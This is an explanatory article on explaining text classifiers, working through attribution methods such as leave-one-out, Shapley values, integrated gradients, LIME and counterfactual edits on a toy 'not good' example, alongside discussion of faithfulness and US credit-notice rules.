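# Explainability of text classifiers: inputs, outputs and what lies between

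## What a text classifier does and what it means to explain one

A text classifier is a model that maps a piece of text to scores for a fixed set of labels. Organisations use such models to sort support tickets into queues, flag toxic comments, file news by topic and separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. Explainability is the effort to tell people, in terms they can follow, why a model produced the labels it did. The need for it grew with neural networks. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) note in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* that older systems worked on words, phrases and their counts, which people had chosen on linguistic grounds and could interpret directly. Neural networks turn the text into long lists of numbers whose individual entries have no obvious meaning.

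### From a sentence to a label

A classifier might have to label the film review "not good" as either "positive" or "negative". A common model for this is BERT, an encoder (a network that turns text into vectors) that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). The software first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front of them. Each token then receives an embedding, which is a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one each for the token, its position and the segment of text it belongs to. At this stage, "good" has the same vector as it would in "very good".

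In each of the twelve layers that follow, an operation called self-attention recomputes every token's vector using information from all the other tokens, to the left and to the right. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "good" also carries some information from "not". In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a vector aligned with "movie" that may be only 80% "movie", with the rest coming from "the" and "good".

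The classifier then keeps a single pooled vector, the one at the classification token, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row of weights per label. This yields one raw score for each label, the logit z. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For two labels, the matrix holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, while the rest of the network has about 110 million. Developers start with a BERT model that has already learned to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia articles, then fine-tune all the weights on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues note that the pooled vector is not a meaningful summary of the text before fine-tuning.

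Linear word-count models are much older and compute the logits directly from the words. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan trained several on 700 positive and 700 negative film reviews, using the 16,165 words that occurred at least four times. Their best model used only the presence or absence of each word and classified 82.9% of reviews correctly.

A prompted large language model has no matrix of label weights. The developer writes an instruction that contains the text and the list of labels, and the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) describes the usual procedure of applying softmax to the logits of the label words alone. The result can change with the order of the labels in the prompt, so an explanation has to cover the prompt as well as the text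 being classified. Often there is no logit available to explain. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) notes in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* that commercial interfaces typically return only a label, or a likelihood figure that users cannot compare across providers. The model may also write out reasoning before it gives the label, which *TextReasoningBench* (2026) treats as generating the reasoning and the label jointly.

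All three kinds of classifier remain in serious use, and the simple ones do better than one might expect. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, compared them on the same 1,000 support tickets in eight categories. Logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs reached 84.7% accuracy, a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) 87.9%, and the best prompted model 47.7%. The prompted models were at a disadvantage, since they were all small and got only the category names and at most 24 examples, while the trained models had learned from 33,486 labelled tickets. Valdes Gonzalez found a much smaller gap with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best prompted model scored 96.5 against 94.8 for the best encoder on film reviews, and 91.4 against 94.6 on news topics (both are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms). In *Baszta*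 (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, a linear model on word and character patterns came within about four points of the fine-tuned encoder on validation data. Vocabulary is evidently enough to label many of the texts in that task, but the encoder may still arrive at its labels in a different way from the linear model.

### Where the weight is the explanation, and where it is not

In a linear model the logit is a sum, z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is 1 if the corresponding word is in the text and 0 if it is not. If the weight of "good" is 2, the word adds 2 to the logit of every text that contains it. The weight is both the connection that produces this effect and the explanation of it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, state more generally that a simple model is its own best explanation.

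Even here, we must choose what to compare the text with. If we compare it with a text without the word, "good" contributes 2. Lundberg and Lee instead compare it with the average text. If words occur independently, the contribution is then w(x − E[x]), where E[x] is the share of texts that contain the word. If that share is 30%, "good" contributes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 when present and 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6 when absent.

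The drawback of this transparency is that "good" adds the same amount to the score in "not good" as anywhere else. Pang and colleagues tried to fix this by tagging every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that a negated "good" became a separate feature with its own weight. Removing the tags lowered accuracy only very slightly on average.

Neural layers can combine words without such a tag. A toy classifier with two words is enough to see what this does to explanation. Let g be 1 when "good" is present and n be 1 when "not" is present, and let the logit for "positive" be

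z = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn

with the logit for "negative" fixed at 0.

| Text | g | n | Logit for "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| "not" | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The contribution of "good" to the score of "not good" depends on the text it is added to. Added to an empty text, "good" raises the logit by 2. Added to a text that already contains "not", it lowers the logit by 1, from −0.5 to −1.5. Both figures are correct, although −1 is not a coefficient in the formula. They differ because of the product term, which is an interaction between the words. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, measure such an interaction as the score with both words, minus the score with each word alone, plus the score with neither. Here that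 is −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3. They argue that negation should appear as an interaction in any sentiment model, and that a network where it is undetectable needs fixing.

The table also leaves open how a network computes these scores. Here are two small networks, built from units that output zero whenever their input is negative:

- Network A: z = 2g − 0.5n − 3·max(0, g + n − 1)
- Network B: z = 2·max(0, g − n) − 0.5n − max(0, g + n − 1)

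Both networks give exactly the four logits in the table. In network A, "good" raises the score by 2 even in "not good", and a unit that is active only when both words are present lowers it by 3. In network B, "not" switches off the positive effect of "good" before it reaches the output. To tell the networks apart, one would have to examine their internal computations, because they give the same scores for the same texts.

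Trained models differ in similar ways, and in their case the difference can change the label. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two sentiment classifiers. A fine-tuned DistilBERT labelled it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a smaller convolutional network labelled it negative with 97.6%. They measured interactions between words and found a positive one between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative ones in the convolutional network, such as between "movie" and "bad".

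### Three questions and some vocabulary

Once the weight and the explanation are no longer the same thing, a request to explain a classifier can mean several things. It can be a request to know which words the output depends on, which attribution methods address by assigning each input word a number for its contribution. It can also be about how those words affect the output inside the model, which researchers trace with tools such as probes (small models that read a property off the embeddings) and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an embedding as a few active features). Or it can be about which texts the model places close together, which researchers study by sorting embeddings into clusters. The toy table reveals little about this grouping, since a network could place "not good" next to "good", with which it shares a word, or next to "terrible", with which it shares a label. A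 classifier can also be made to give its own reasons along with the label.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, for example that deleting "not" from "not good" moves the logit from −1.5 to 2. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many texts, for example that "not" lowers the logit by 0.5 on its own and by 3.5 next to "good". The statement that "good" raises the logit by 2 is true as a local explanation of the text "good" but false as a global one. A post hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model not designed to give one. The alternative is a model with built-in explanations, which *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) calls self-explanatory (NLP is natural language processing).

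### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish between faithfulness and plausibility, and much of the argument in this field depends on that distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a linear classifier gives "good" a weight of 1 and "not" a weight of −2, so it labels "not good" negative. Most people would accept the explanation that "not" reversed the meaning of "good", but the model only adds the weights. If "bad" has a weight of −1, "not bad" scores −3, lower than "bad" alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a weather model that really does base its forecast of rain on the anger of the god of thunder.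 An explanation that reported this would be faithful but implausible, and the model's designers would need to know it.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model actually reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. They conclude that human ratings should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

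They extend the warning to tests of whether explanations help users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the classifier reached its label. This argument seems right, but it shows only that usefulness is poor evidence of faithfulness. Usefulness can still be a goal in its own right.

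How, then, can anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Networks A and B are a counterexample to the assumption about predictions, and the term −3gn violates independence. The assumption about similar inputs is hard to apply to text because one cannot change a word by a very small amount. Jacovi and Goldberg do not defend the assumptions. Every explanation simplifies, they argue, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails and call it unfaithful. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask for which models, tasks and kinds of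 input an explanation is faithful enough to use. They apply the same standard to models with built-in explanations, arguing that the claim that such a model is interpretable needs to be tested.

### Shortcuts

Faithful explanations are useful partly because a classifier can be accurate for bad reasons. It may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task itself. Lyu and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models do decently on some standard datasets when given only the second sentence, even though the task requires both, because the people who built the datasets left statistical cues in the wording.

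Pang and colleagues guarded against such shortcuts in 2002. They deleted the star ratings from the reviews, which would have given the answer away, and capped the number of reviews per author so that a few prolific writers would not dominate. Their work also shows that shortcuts are hard to recognise by eye. Two graduate students each listed telling words, and simple counts of those words classified 58% and 64% of reviews correctly. A list drawn up after looking at word statistics, which included the test data, reached 69%, and it contained "still" and the question mark. Neither looks like a sign of opinion at first, but reviewers write sentences like "What was the director thinking?" The question mark may be fair evidence in film reviews and worthless in customer emails, so whether it is a shortcut depends on the task. A faithful explanation would show that the model uses it, but someone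 who knows the task still has to judge whether it should.

### Who uses which kind of explanation

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, tried to measure what explainability researchers do. They retrieved 14,676 papers on explaining language models of all kinds, classifiers included. A large language model read the titles and abstracts, discarded the irrelevant papers and labeled the remaining 2,009, which date from 2015 to 2024. One of the two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and agreed with the model's label for the kind of explanation in 92% of cases.

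| Kind of explanation | NLP and computer science (1,495 papers) | Other fields (514 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Word or feature attribution | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution packages | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Explanations in natural language | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Probing | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| Mechanistic study of internal components | 11.2% | 1.8% |
| Clustering | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Self-explaining models | 6.6% | 4.9% |

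Attribution is the most common method in both groups, but not in every field. In neuroscience, where researchers try to match a model's embeddings to brain activity, 64% of the papers used probing. Mechanistic work on internal components is almost absent outside computer science. Calderon and Reichart infer that people who use models without building them care less about the internals, but they also point to convenience, since LIME, SHAP and clustering come in well-documented software. Either or both reasons could explain the counts. The clustering figure probably overstates interest in models, because it includes topic modelling, which researchers often use to explore a collection of texts rather than to explain a classifier.

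Needs vary by field as well. In healthcare, 66.5% of the papers used local explanations, as one would expect where the concern is a particular patient, and in neuroscience 75% used global ones. (Where an abstract did not reveal the scope, Calderon and Reichart often filled it in from the kind of method, so these percentages partly restate which methods each field prefers.)

Large language models quickly made explanations in natural language more common. Outside computer science, such explanations appeared in 48.7% of the 2023 and 2024 papers that used a large language model and 6.2% of those that did not. Calderon and Reichart find this rapid adoption concerning because researchers still dispute whether such explanations are faithful.

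## The case for explaining outputs by the words of the input

Attributing a classifier's output to the input words is appealing largely because the text is the one part of the process everybody can read. Suppose a moderation model labels a comment toxic, and an attribution method gives the word "kill" the highest score. The writer can reply that the comment was about killing weeds, or can rewrite it, and the moderator can judge the complaint without knowing what an embedding is. Neither of them could dispute an explanation that referred to the 400th entry of a vector.

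Most of these methods also work without access to the classifier's internals, by feeding it altered versions of the text and comparing the outputs. Lyu and colleagues sort explanation methods into five families and list only counterfactual intervention, which means changing something and observing the effect on the prediction, as possible without such access. Leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual edits can all run this way, whereas gradient times input and integrated gradients need the model's gradients. Being able to work without internal access matters to auditors and to customers of commercial models that return only a label. With only a label, they cannot measure how far a word moves the logit, but they can still look for edits that change the label.

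Anyone who can edit the text can also test the explanation. If "not" is the reason that "not good" was labeled negative, deleting "not" should change the label, which takes a second to check. Defenders of this approach can accept that interesting things happen inside the model. But networks A and B from the toy example give the same scores, so a reviewer whose review was mislabeled would have to make the same edits with either network, and the difference between them has no practical consequences for that reviewer.

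### Reasons for refusing a loan

US credit law already requires explanations in terms of the input. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons. Stating that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough, according to the regulation as quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum. Most credit models score the entries on a form rather than text, but the same attribution methods work on form entries as on words.

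The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that interprets this regulation, says in its *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The rule therefore puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is acceptable without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

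The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when complex algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. The agency withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, still describe the duty as current law.

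Colorado will soon let bank customers contest the input. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct errors, such as a wrong income figure. Attribution would still be useful, since customers cannot tell from a long list of data which error to dispute first.

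The law lets the lender choose how to pick the reasons it gives from a scoring system. The CFPB accepts several methods and describes two. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and 20 for income. If people who just passed average 16 and 22, the shortfalls are 6 and 2, and the main reason is residence. If all applicants average 14 and 30, the shortfalls are 4 and 10, and the main reason is income. Both notices would be accurate, but they would lead the applicant to try to fix different things.

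Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that a US bank has proposed for this task. It ranks possible notices of a fixed length by their mean B-Shap contribution, a kind of Shapley value (explained below) measured against a baseline. They found that the disclosure setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others.

### Deleting words one at a time

The toy classifier from the previous section, z = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, is simple enough to apply each method to by hand. Its logit is 2 for "good", −0.5 for "not", −1.5 for "not good" and 0 for a text with neither word.

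Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, deletes one word and records the change. If f(x) is the score of the text x, the attribution of word i is

φ_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Without "good" the logit is −0.5, so "good" gets −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1. Without "not" the logit is 2, so "not" gets −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. A text of d words needs only d + 1 runs of the classifier, and each number is a prediction that a user can check directly.

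The attributions add up to −4.5, although "not good" scores only 1.5 less than a text with neither word. Each deletion also removes the interaction of −3, so the total includes it twice. When words are redundant, the total can instead leave out their effect. Suppose a classifier subtracts 2 from the logit if a review contains "awful", "terrible" or both. In a review that contains both, deleting either one leaves the logit unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both words 0.

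Gradient times input replaces the deletions with calculus. The gradient ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the score changes as input i changes by a tiny amount, and software can compute the gradients for all inputs in a single backward pass through the network. The attribution is

φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The gradient for "good" is 2 − 3n, which is −1 when "not" is present. The gradient for "not" is −0.5 − 3g, which is −3.5 when "good" is present. Both inputs equal 1, so multiplying each gradient by its input again gives attributions of −1 and −3.5. In BERT, each token's input is a vector, so one multiplies every entry by its gradient and adds the products.

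The two methods agree here only because the toy logit changes linearly as either word fades in or out. They give different results when the score levels off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Setting x to 0 lowers the score by 0.993, but the curve is so flat at x = 1 that gradient times input is only 0.034. Gradient times input can therefore make a word look irrelevant because the classifier is already sure of its label.

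### Dividing the score among the words

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on how to divide the joint earnings of a group of players. For a classifier, the players are the words. One adds the words to an empty text one at a time, notes how much each changes the score when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of words that leaves out i, v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. An order here is the sequence in which the calculation adds the words, which keep their places in the sentence.

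Two words can be added in two orders. If "good" is added first, it raises the score by 2, and "not" then lowers it by 3.5. If "not" is added first, it lowers the score by 0.5, and "good" then lowers it by 1. The averages are +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not", which sum to −1.5, the whole difference between "not good" and a text with neither word. In the review with "awful" and "terrible", each word gets −1, which seems better than 0.

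Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- The attributions sum to the total.
- Words that always have the same effect get the same number.
- A word that never changes the score gets 0.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, so are its attributions.

The toy formula shows why these requirements allow only one way to divide the score. It is a sum of three scores: 2 if "good" is present, −0.5 if "not" is present, and −3 if both are. The 2 must go entirely to "good" and the −0.5 to "not". The words play equal roles in the −3, so each must get −1.5. The totals are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for "good" and −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 for "not". The even split is debatable, since many people would blame the −3 on "not", but we would need a reason to treat the words differently.

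The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs 2^d versions of a text with d words, which is over a million for a 20-word review, so in practice software samples word orders or subsets.

Integrated gradients is the closest equivalent for users who have access to the gradients. It starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

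IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

On the line from a baseline with neither word, both inputs equal α, which goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for "good" is 2 − 3α, which averages +0.5, and the gradient for "not" is −0.5 − 3α, which averages −2. These averages match the Shapley values. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In the flattened-curve example, integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993, since it includes the steep part that gradient times input misses. Software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 steps.

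| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −3.5 | −4.5 | effect of deleting the word from this text |
| Gradient times input | −1 | −3.5 | −4.5 | slope at this text, scaled by the input |
| Shapley values | +0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | average effect of adding the word, over all orders |
| Integrated gradients from zero | +0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | average slope on the way from no words to this text |

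In this text, which contains "not", the word "good" counts against a positive label. Averaged over texts with and without "not", it counts in favour, because the +2 it adds on its own outweighs the −1 it adds alongside "not". The two results are consistent but easy to misuse. A user who takes the Shapley value of +0.5 to mean that deleting "good" will lower the logit by 0.5 will see the logit rise by 1. Sarpong and Commey found statements that make this mistake in published applied work. Leave-one-out is more relevant for somebody who wants to change one thing in a text or a loan application, while Shapley values are better suited to dividing responsibility for a result among everything that contributed to it.

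A user can also report the interaction separately instead of dividing it between the words. The Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to groups of words, assigns 2 to "good", −0.5 to "not" and −3 to the pair. For this text, it reproduces the formula exactly, but a text of 20 words has 190 pairs, and few readers will want to see them all.

### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME builds a simple imitation of the classifier that only has to work near one text. It deletes words at random to make many altered copies, scores each copy with the classifier, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model to the scores, usually one restricted to a few words. If z_i is 1 when a copy keeps word i and 0 when it does not, and π(z) is the weight of the copy, LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

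Σ_z π(z) · ( f(z) − β₀ − Σ_i β_i z_i )² + a penalty for complexity

The coefficients are the attributions. For "not good" there are only four possible copies, so no sampling is necessary. Let the full text have weight 1, each copy with one word deleted weight w, and the copy with both deleted weight w². A small w makes the neighbourhood narrow. Without the penalty, the best fit is

β_good = 2 − 3/(1 + w)  and  β_not = −0.5 − 3/(1 + w)

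Copies containing "not" carry 1/(1 + w) of the total weight, whether or not they contain "good". "Good" has an effect of 2 in copies without "not" and −1 in copies with it, so its average effect is 2 − 3/(1 + w).

| w | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | −1 | −3.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −2 |

LIME gives the same result as leave-one-out when the neighbourhood is narrow, and the same result as Shapley values when the weights are equal. The sign of the score for "good" changes at w = 0.5. A user could get a positive, negative or zero score from the same software on the same text by changing a setting that many people leave at its default.

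The fit is only approximate. At w = 1 the linear model gives "not good" a logit of −0.75, half the true figure of −1.5. KernelSHAP, a version of LIME that Lundberg and Lee designed to produce Shapley values, avoids this with a particular choice of weights. A copy that keeps k of the d words gets the weight

π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, so the model must match the classifier exactly on those two. In the toy case the attributions must therefore sum to −1.5. The single-word copies, with logits 2 and −0.5, have equal weight, and the closest fit that respects the constraint lowers both by 1.5, to +0.5 and −2. With longer texts, equal weights no longer give Shapley values, and the special weights become necessary.

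### The smallest edit that changes the label

A counterfactual edit is an altered text that gets a different label. The aim is to find the smallest one:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to label(x′) ≠ label(x)

For "not good", deleting "good" leaves a logit of −0.5, and the label stays negative. Deleting "not" gives a logit of 2, and the label becomes positive with a probability of 0.88. If deletions are the only edits allowed, the explanation is that the review would have been positive without "not". This explanation contains no numbers that a user could misread, and finding it requires only the classifier's labels. Explanations of this kind also translate directly into advice, such as how much more income an applicant would have needed to get a loan.

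The explanation omits "good", which affected the score but not enough to change the label. Several edits can also be equally small, and the software has to show one or all of them. In the review with "awful" and "terrible", the smallest edit may have to remove both words. If replacements are allowed as well as deletions, changing "not good" to "very good" is as small an edit as any other one-word replacement, but changing it to "not bad" does not change the label, because this classifier has no term for "bad" and returns −0.5.

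Another approach is to look for words that are enough to preserve the label. The Anchors method searches for a rule under which the prediction stays the same with high probability while the rest of the text varies. Here the presence of "not" is such a rule, since the toy classifier labels any text containing "not" as negative, with or without "good". Deleting "not" also changes the label. Together these two facts are probably the most useful short explanation of this prediction, and neither depends on how one divides the interaction between the two words.

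### What the user has chosen

The four pairs of numbers above all came from one formula and one text, so the differences between them must come from the methods. Sarpong and Commey reviewed 105 works and traced such differences to five choices, at least one of which every additive attribution method has to make. All five can change the number for "good" in "not good":

| Choice | What it settles | Attribution of "good" |
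|---|---|---|
| Reference, or baseline | what to compare the text with | +0.5 against a text with neither word; 0 against "good"; −1 against "not" |
| Path | how to get from the baseline to the text | +0.5 on a straight line; +2 if "good" comes in first; −1 if it comes in last |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered texts count as near | −0.4 in LIME with w = 0.25; +0.5 with w = 1 |
| Value function | what it means for a word to be absent | +0.17 or +0.04 in the collection described below |
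| Conservation rule | how to pass the score back through the layers | +0.5 in network A; −0.5 in network B |

The baseline often matters most, and choosing one commits the user to a view of what a neutral text is. An empty text is a natural baseline when words are deleted, but the usual zero baseline in a transformer is a vector of zeros, which is not the embedding of any word. Lundberg and Lee avoid this by comparing with the average text, but this makes the explanation depend on the collection of texts. If the words occur independently, "good" gets a positive Shapley value in "not good" when fewer than a third of the texts contain "not", and a negative one when more than a third do. A company that moved its classifier from short product reviews to long ones might see the value for "good" change sign even though the model stayed the same.

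The value function raises a similar problem when words occur together. In a collection with equal numbers of three texts ("good", "not good" and one with neither word), the score for "not" with "good" left out can be calculated in two ways. One is to fill in "good" at the rate it occurs in the whole collection. This includes cases of "not" without "good", which the collection does not contain, and gives "good" an attribution of +0.17. The other is to average only over real texts that contain "not". All of them also contain "good", so adding "good" to "not" changes nothing, and its attribution falls to +0.04. Sarpong and Commey describe a lasting dispute over which method is right. Filling in words independently isolates what the model does with each word, but it tests the model on texts that nobody writes.

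Layer-wise relevance propagation and similar methods use conservation rules. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, splitting it at each unit in proportion to what the inputs contributed. In network A, "good" contributes 2 directly and shares the −3 from the unit for both words equally with "not", so it gets +0.5. In network B, "not" switches off the unit through which "good" has its positive effect, so the two words share only a −1 and "good" gets −0.5. (Both calculations leave the constant inside the unit out of the split.) Integrated gradients from zero also gives "good" −0.5 in network B, under the usual software convention for units exactly at zero. The two networks give the same outputs for all four texts but different outputs for the blends between them, such as half a "good" and half a "not", and integrated gradients passes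 through those blends. Shapley values use only the four texts, so in both networks they are +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not".

Explaining an output by its input also requires choosing a unit of text. If the unit is the whole phrase "not good", every method that compares it with an empty text gives it −1.5. The methods then agree, but the explanation no longer includes information about the individual words. BERT's tokens can be pieces of words, so someone has to decide how to combine their scores before showing them to a reader. Exact calculations require less computation with larger units, since a review of five sentences has only 32 versions, but the result doesn't show which word in a sentence affected the output.

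Users must also decide which score to explain. The toy classifier labels "not good" negative, but its logit for "negative" is fixed at 0, so every method would give every word an attribution of 0 when explaining that logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so with two labels, the difference between the two logits is a safer target than either one alone.

Sarpong and Commey turn these points into a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. Three items specify the question: the model and the exact score, the unit of text together with any processing before display, and the baseline. Four specify the method: the value function or perturbations, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties that hold, and the number of samples with the random seeds. The remaining three cover evidence: whether randomising the model's weights or training labels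 changes the attributions, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failures that could apply. The list is sensible, and a study could report most of it in a paragraph. For the Shapley values above, the first seven items amount to saying that the values explain the logit for "positive" word by word, use a text with neither word as the baseline, and are computed exactly by deleting words.

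They go a little too far in their stronger conclusion that when two methods rest on different choices, a disagreement between them reflects the choices and not the model. If the toy classifier had no interaction between words, leave-one-out, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients would all give the same numbers from the same empty baseline. The gap between −1 and +0.5 is exactly half the size of the interaction. A user who knows how two methods differ can therefore treat a gap between them as a sign that the words interact.

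### Recent methods for transformers and language models

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change what attribution compares the text with. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, designed theirs for transformer classifiers. They noticed that earlier methods, which multiply a token's embedding at each layer by its gradient, pick up features that have little to do with the label. For the review "It is very slow.", which BERT labelled negative, one such method failed to single out "slow". Contrast-CAT first subtracts the embedding at the same position in a reference text. For a label c, the attribution of token i is

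I_i = Σ_ℓ a_i^ℓ · Σ_j [ (∂f_c/∂A_i^ℓ) ⊙ (A_i^ℓ − R_i^ℓ) ]_j

where A_i^ℓ is the token's embedding at layer ℓ, R_i^ℓ is the reference embedding, ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and a_i^ℓ is the average attention the model gives the token at that layer. The references are training texts to which the classifier gives a score below 0.001 for label c. In effect the baseline is a set of real texts that clearly do not have the label. On the toy classifier, using "good" as the reference for "not good" would cancel the shared word and leave all the credit with "not".

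Han and colleagues store 30 references per class and compute one set of attributions for each reference. For each set, they delete the top-ranked tokens one by one and measure how far the probability of the label falls. They then average only the sets with large drops.

The Contrast-CAT paper compares its method with eleven others on BERT and four collections of reviews. The main measure was how far the label's probability fell after deleting the 10% to 90% of tokens ranked most relevant, summarised so that higher is better. Contrast-CAT scored 0.703 on Amazon reviews, against 0.560 for the next best method, and 0.738 against 0.644 on IMDB film reviews. It beat the runner-up by an average factor of 1.30 on this measure and 2.25 on a related one based on log-odds. When the least relevant tokens were deleted first, where a good method should leave the label intact, the factors were 1.34 and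 1.03.

The choice of references accounts for much of this. The Amazon score fell to 0.513 with random references and to 0.144 with references of the same label. The comparison somewhat favours Contrast-CAT, because the method selects its attributions with a deletion test much like the one Han and colleagues use to grade the results. The eleven competitors did not include LIME, Shapley values or integrated gradients, so the gains are over other methods that use attention, embeddings or relevance propagation.

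Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object to altered texts altogether. LIME and sampled Shapley values, they argue, explain a model through synthetic inputs that do not come from the distribution it learned from. Their method, DFAX, takes a collection of real inputs with the labels that the classifier gave them. A feature's score is how common its value is among inputs with the same label as the one under study, minus how common it is among the rest. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of "good", "not good" and "not". Half the negative texts contain "good", and so does every positive one, so "good" scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 as evidence for "negative", while "not" scores 1 − 0 = +1. (DFAX uses smoothed density estimates where this example uses plain shares.)

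Li and Ting report that DFAX was more effective and faster than existing black-box methods in tests on ten datasets, one of them text. However, it examines only one feature at a time. "Good" would score −0.5 in every text labelled negative, whatever the words around it, so the score cannot show that "not" reversed its effect. DFAX also never runs the classifier on a new input. Li and Ting point out that it works just as well on the true labels with no classifier involved, which suggests that it describes what tends to go with a label more than how a model arrived at it. They accept that LIME and sampled Shapley values serve a different purpose, understanding a model across all possible inputs, but think this has few practical uses. Moderation may be one of them, since people who want to get past a filter write unusual text on purpose.

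For language models, the output is usually a string of tokens rather than a score for a fixed label, and the same prompt can produce different strings. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for such models as largely an open problem. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose a version of leave-one-out that does not leave a hole in the prompt. For a prompt p and a response r, the score of prompt token i is

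A_i = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) ]

The denominator is the average probability of the response over every token that could stand in position i, weighted by that token's likelihood under the model given the rest of the prompt. These likelihoods are derived from the model's own next-token probabilities, so the method has no settings to adjust. However, it requires access to those probabilities, and the full average runs over the whole vocabulary.

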